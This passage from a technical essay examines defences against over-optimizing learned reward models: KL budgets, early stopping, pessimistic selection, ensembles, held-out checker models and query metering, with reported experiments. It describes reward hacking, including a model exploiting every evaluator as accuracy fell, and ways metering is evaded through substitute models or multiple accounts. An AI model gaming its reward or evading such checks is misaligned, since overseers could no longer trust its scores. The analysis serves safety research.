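A developer who limits a system's KL divergence doesn't have to set the budget very precisely. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, half the ideal KL divergence gives 91% of the maximum gain, and twice the ideal gives 83%. If the ideal is 4 nats, that range is about 19 to 8,100 draws. Aouad and colleagues would let the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats.

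KL penalties did little in the image experiments by Lee and colleagues, where ImageReward fell far below its starting level under DDPO and DRaFT with or without the penalty. Stopping early helped much more, since DDPO's ImageReward fell only after the first 100 epochs. However, a developer needs a measure other than the training score to know when to stop.

### Pessimistic selection

Another weakness of a KL budget is that it barely restricts very rare outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the original system's outputs y. In the example with rare bonuses, raising the share of one-in-a-trillion outputs to one in 10,000 added almost no KL divergence, but it produces a χ² divergence of about 5,000.

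Their method draws N outputs and gives each one the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its score and β sets how cautious the method is. It chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through a set of outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Suppose four outputs score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.5, λ is −0.05 and the top output has about a 53% chance of being returned. With β = 0.1, only the top output has a positive weight, so the method returns it, as best-of-4 would.

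Huang and colleagues call this approach pessimistic because it discounts high scores on outputs that the generator rarely produces. If scores run from 0 to R, no output can become more than about R/β times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an error that occurs once in a million outputs stays at about one in 100,000 or below, however large N is. Best-of-n would probably find it after a few million draws. Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems, the gap between best-of-n and the best achievable result grows in proportion to √N. Their guarantee for pessimistic selection does not get worse with N.

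Tests of both methods used the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini alone, with error margins of about 1.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
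| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison is biased toward pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for pessimism in each case but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which may be far past that method's peak. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. Still, both methods use only scores, so the results show that using the same scores differently can prevent much of the loss.

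The owner of an approval model could also run the selection and return only the chosen output. Returning one of 8,192 outputs reveals at most log 8,192 (about 9 nats) of information about their scores, whereas releasing all the scores could reveal far more.

### More than one approval model

Averaging several approval models reduces the errors they do not share. In the example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs had an average true approval of 2.72. Averaging four models with independent errors would raise this to 3.44, while selecting by true approval would give 3.85. But if half of each model's error variance is shared by all the models, averaging four would give 3.02, and adding more models would not raise it above about 3.1.

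*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences and found that they reduce reward hacking, though several real hacks still got past them. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier study that was more optimistic about ensembles but used synthetic labels.

*UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that ensembles built with LoRA were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, but it gives no figures for the difference. This is the result one would expect if more varied models share fewer errors.

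*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) describes training a language model to solve mathematics problems using other models' judgments instead of correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward curve smoother than using one, but training ended in the same collapse, with the ensemble's reward still rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell. The trained model seemed to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators, much as Nguyen and colleagues' search found pictures that fooled three classifiers at once.

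A developer can instead keep a second approval model out of the optimization and use it only to check results. If the choice of output does not depend on the second model's errors, I is zero and so is the bias in Russo and Zou's sense. In the normal example, the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs scores 5.45 on the model that selected it. A second model with independent errors would give it 2.72 on average, which is its true approval. If the two models share half their error variance, the second gives it 4.09, which is 1.36 too high.

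Real models share errors, but a held-out model can still be useful. A second copy of AlexNet was seldom as confident about the pictures that fooled the first. The control forests in the molecule experiments were less useful, since they failed to flag some molecules that no chemist would want.

A held-out model becomes less useful each time a developer acts on its scores. Choosing the best of 20 training checkpoints can draw up to log 20 = 3.0 nats of information from those scores, which allows a bias of up to 2.4σ. The real bias would probably be smaller because checkpoints from one run are similar. A mechanism like Thresholdout could limit what a developer learns by revealing information about the held-out model's scores mainly when they diverge from the first model's.

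### Combining gradient isolation with a meter

The owner of an approval model can enforce only some of these limits. The owner can decide whose queries to answer, how many, and how precisely, but KL budgets, early stopping and pessimistic selection normally depend on whoever runs the optimizer.

A cap on queries stops an optimizer after fewer steps when each query returns only a score. In the theoretical example with 1,000 dimensions, a cap of 1,000 queries would have stopped the score-only optimizer after ten steps, when true approval was near its peak. An optimizer with gradients needs only one query per step, so it could have gone far beyond the peak under the same cap. But the owner would need to know where the peak is to choose the right cap, and an optimizer that takes longer steps could still go past the peak before reaching the cap.

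DDPO needed 50,000 queries to the aesthetic predictor to reach a score of 7.4, so a cap of 5,000 would stop it after a tenth of them. If DRaFT's 200-fold advantage in speed applies to queries, DRaFT would reach the same score with about 250. The cap also has to limit score-only methods that are more efficient than DDPO. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, training on a surrogate's gradients raised the score much more than a policy gradient did with the same number of queries.

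If queries are not limited, withholding a reward model's gradients only makes it more expensive to optimize against. A developer who trains a chatbot against the company's own reward model can pay for more queries and keep optimizing after the chatbot's actual quality has peaked, as happens in ordinary RLHF. The added expense may stop someone with a small budget, as any other expense would.

Metering also works only while the weights are secret, because anyone with a copy can run unlimited queries offline. Even if the weights stay secret, an optimizer that collects enough scores can train a substitute model and query that without limit. The total number of scores released therefore matters more than the number released in any one month.

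The count also has to cover all of a user's accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when a competitor holds M accounts, the Ladder needs about M times as many labels to stay equally accurate. A per-account cap on an approval model has the same weakness, because a user with 20 accounts can pool the scores and train one substitute on all of them. The owner could replace the approval model periodically to make old scores less useful, but some errors would probably carry over, as many did between the two copies of AlexNet.
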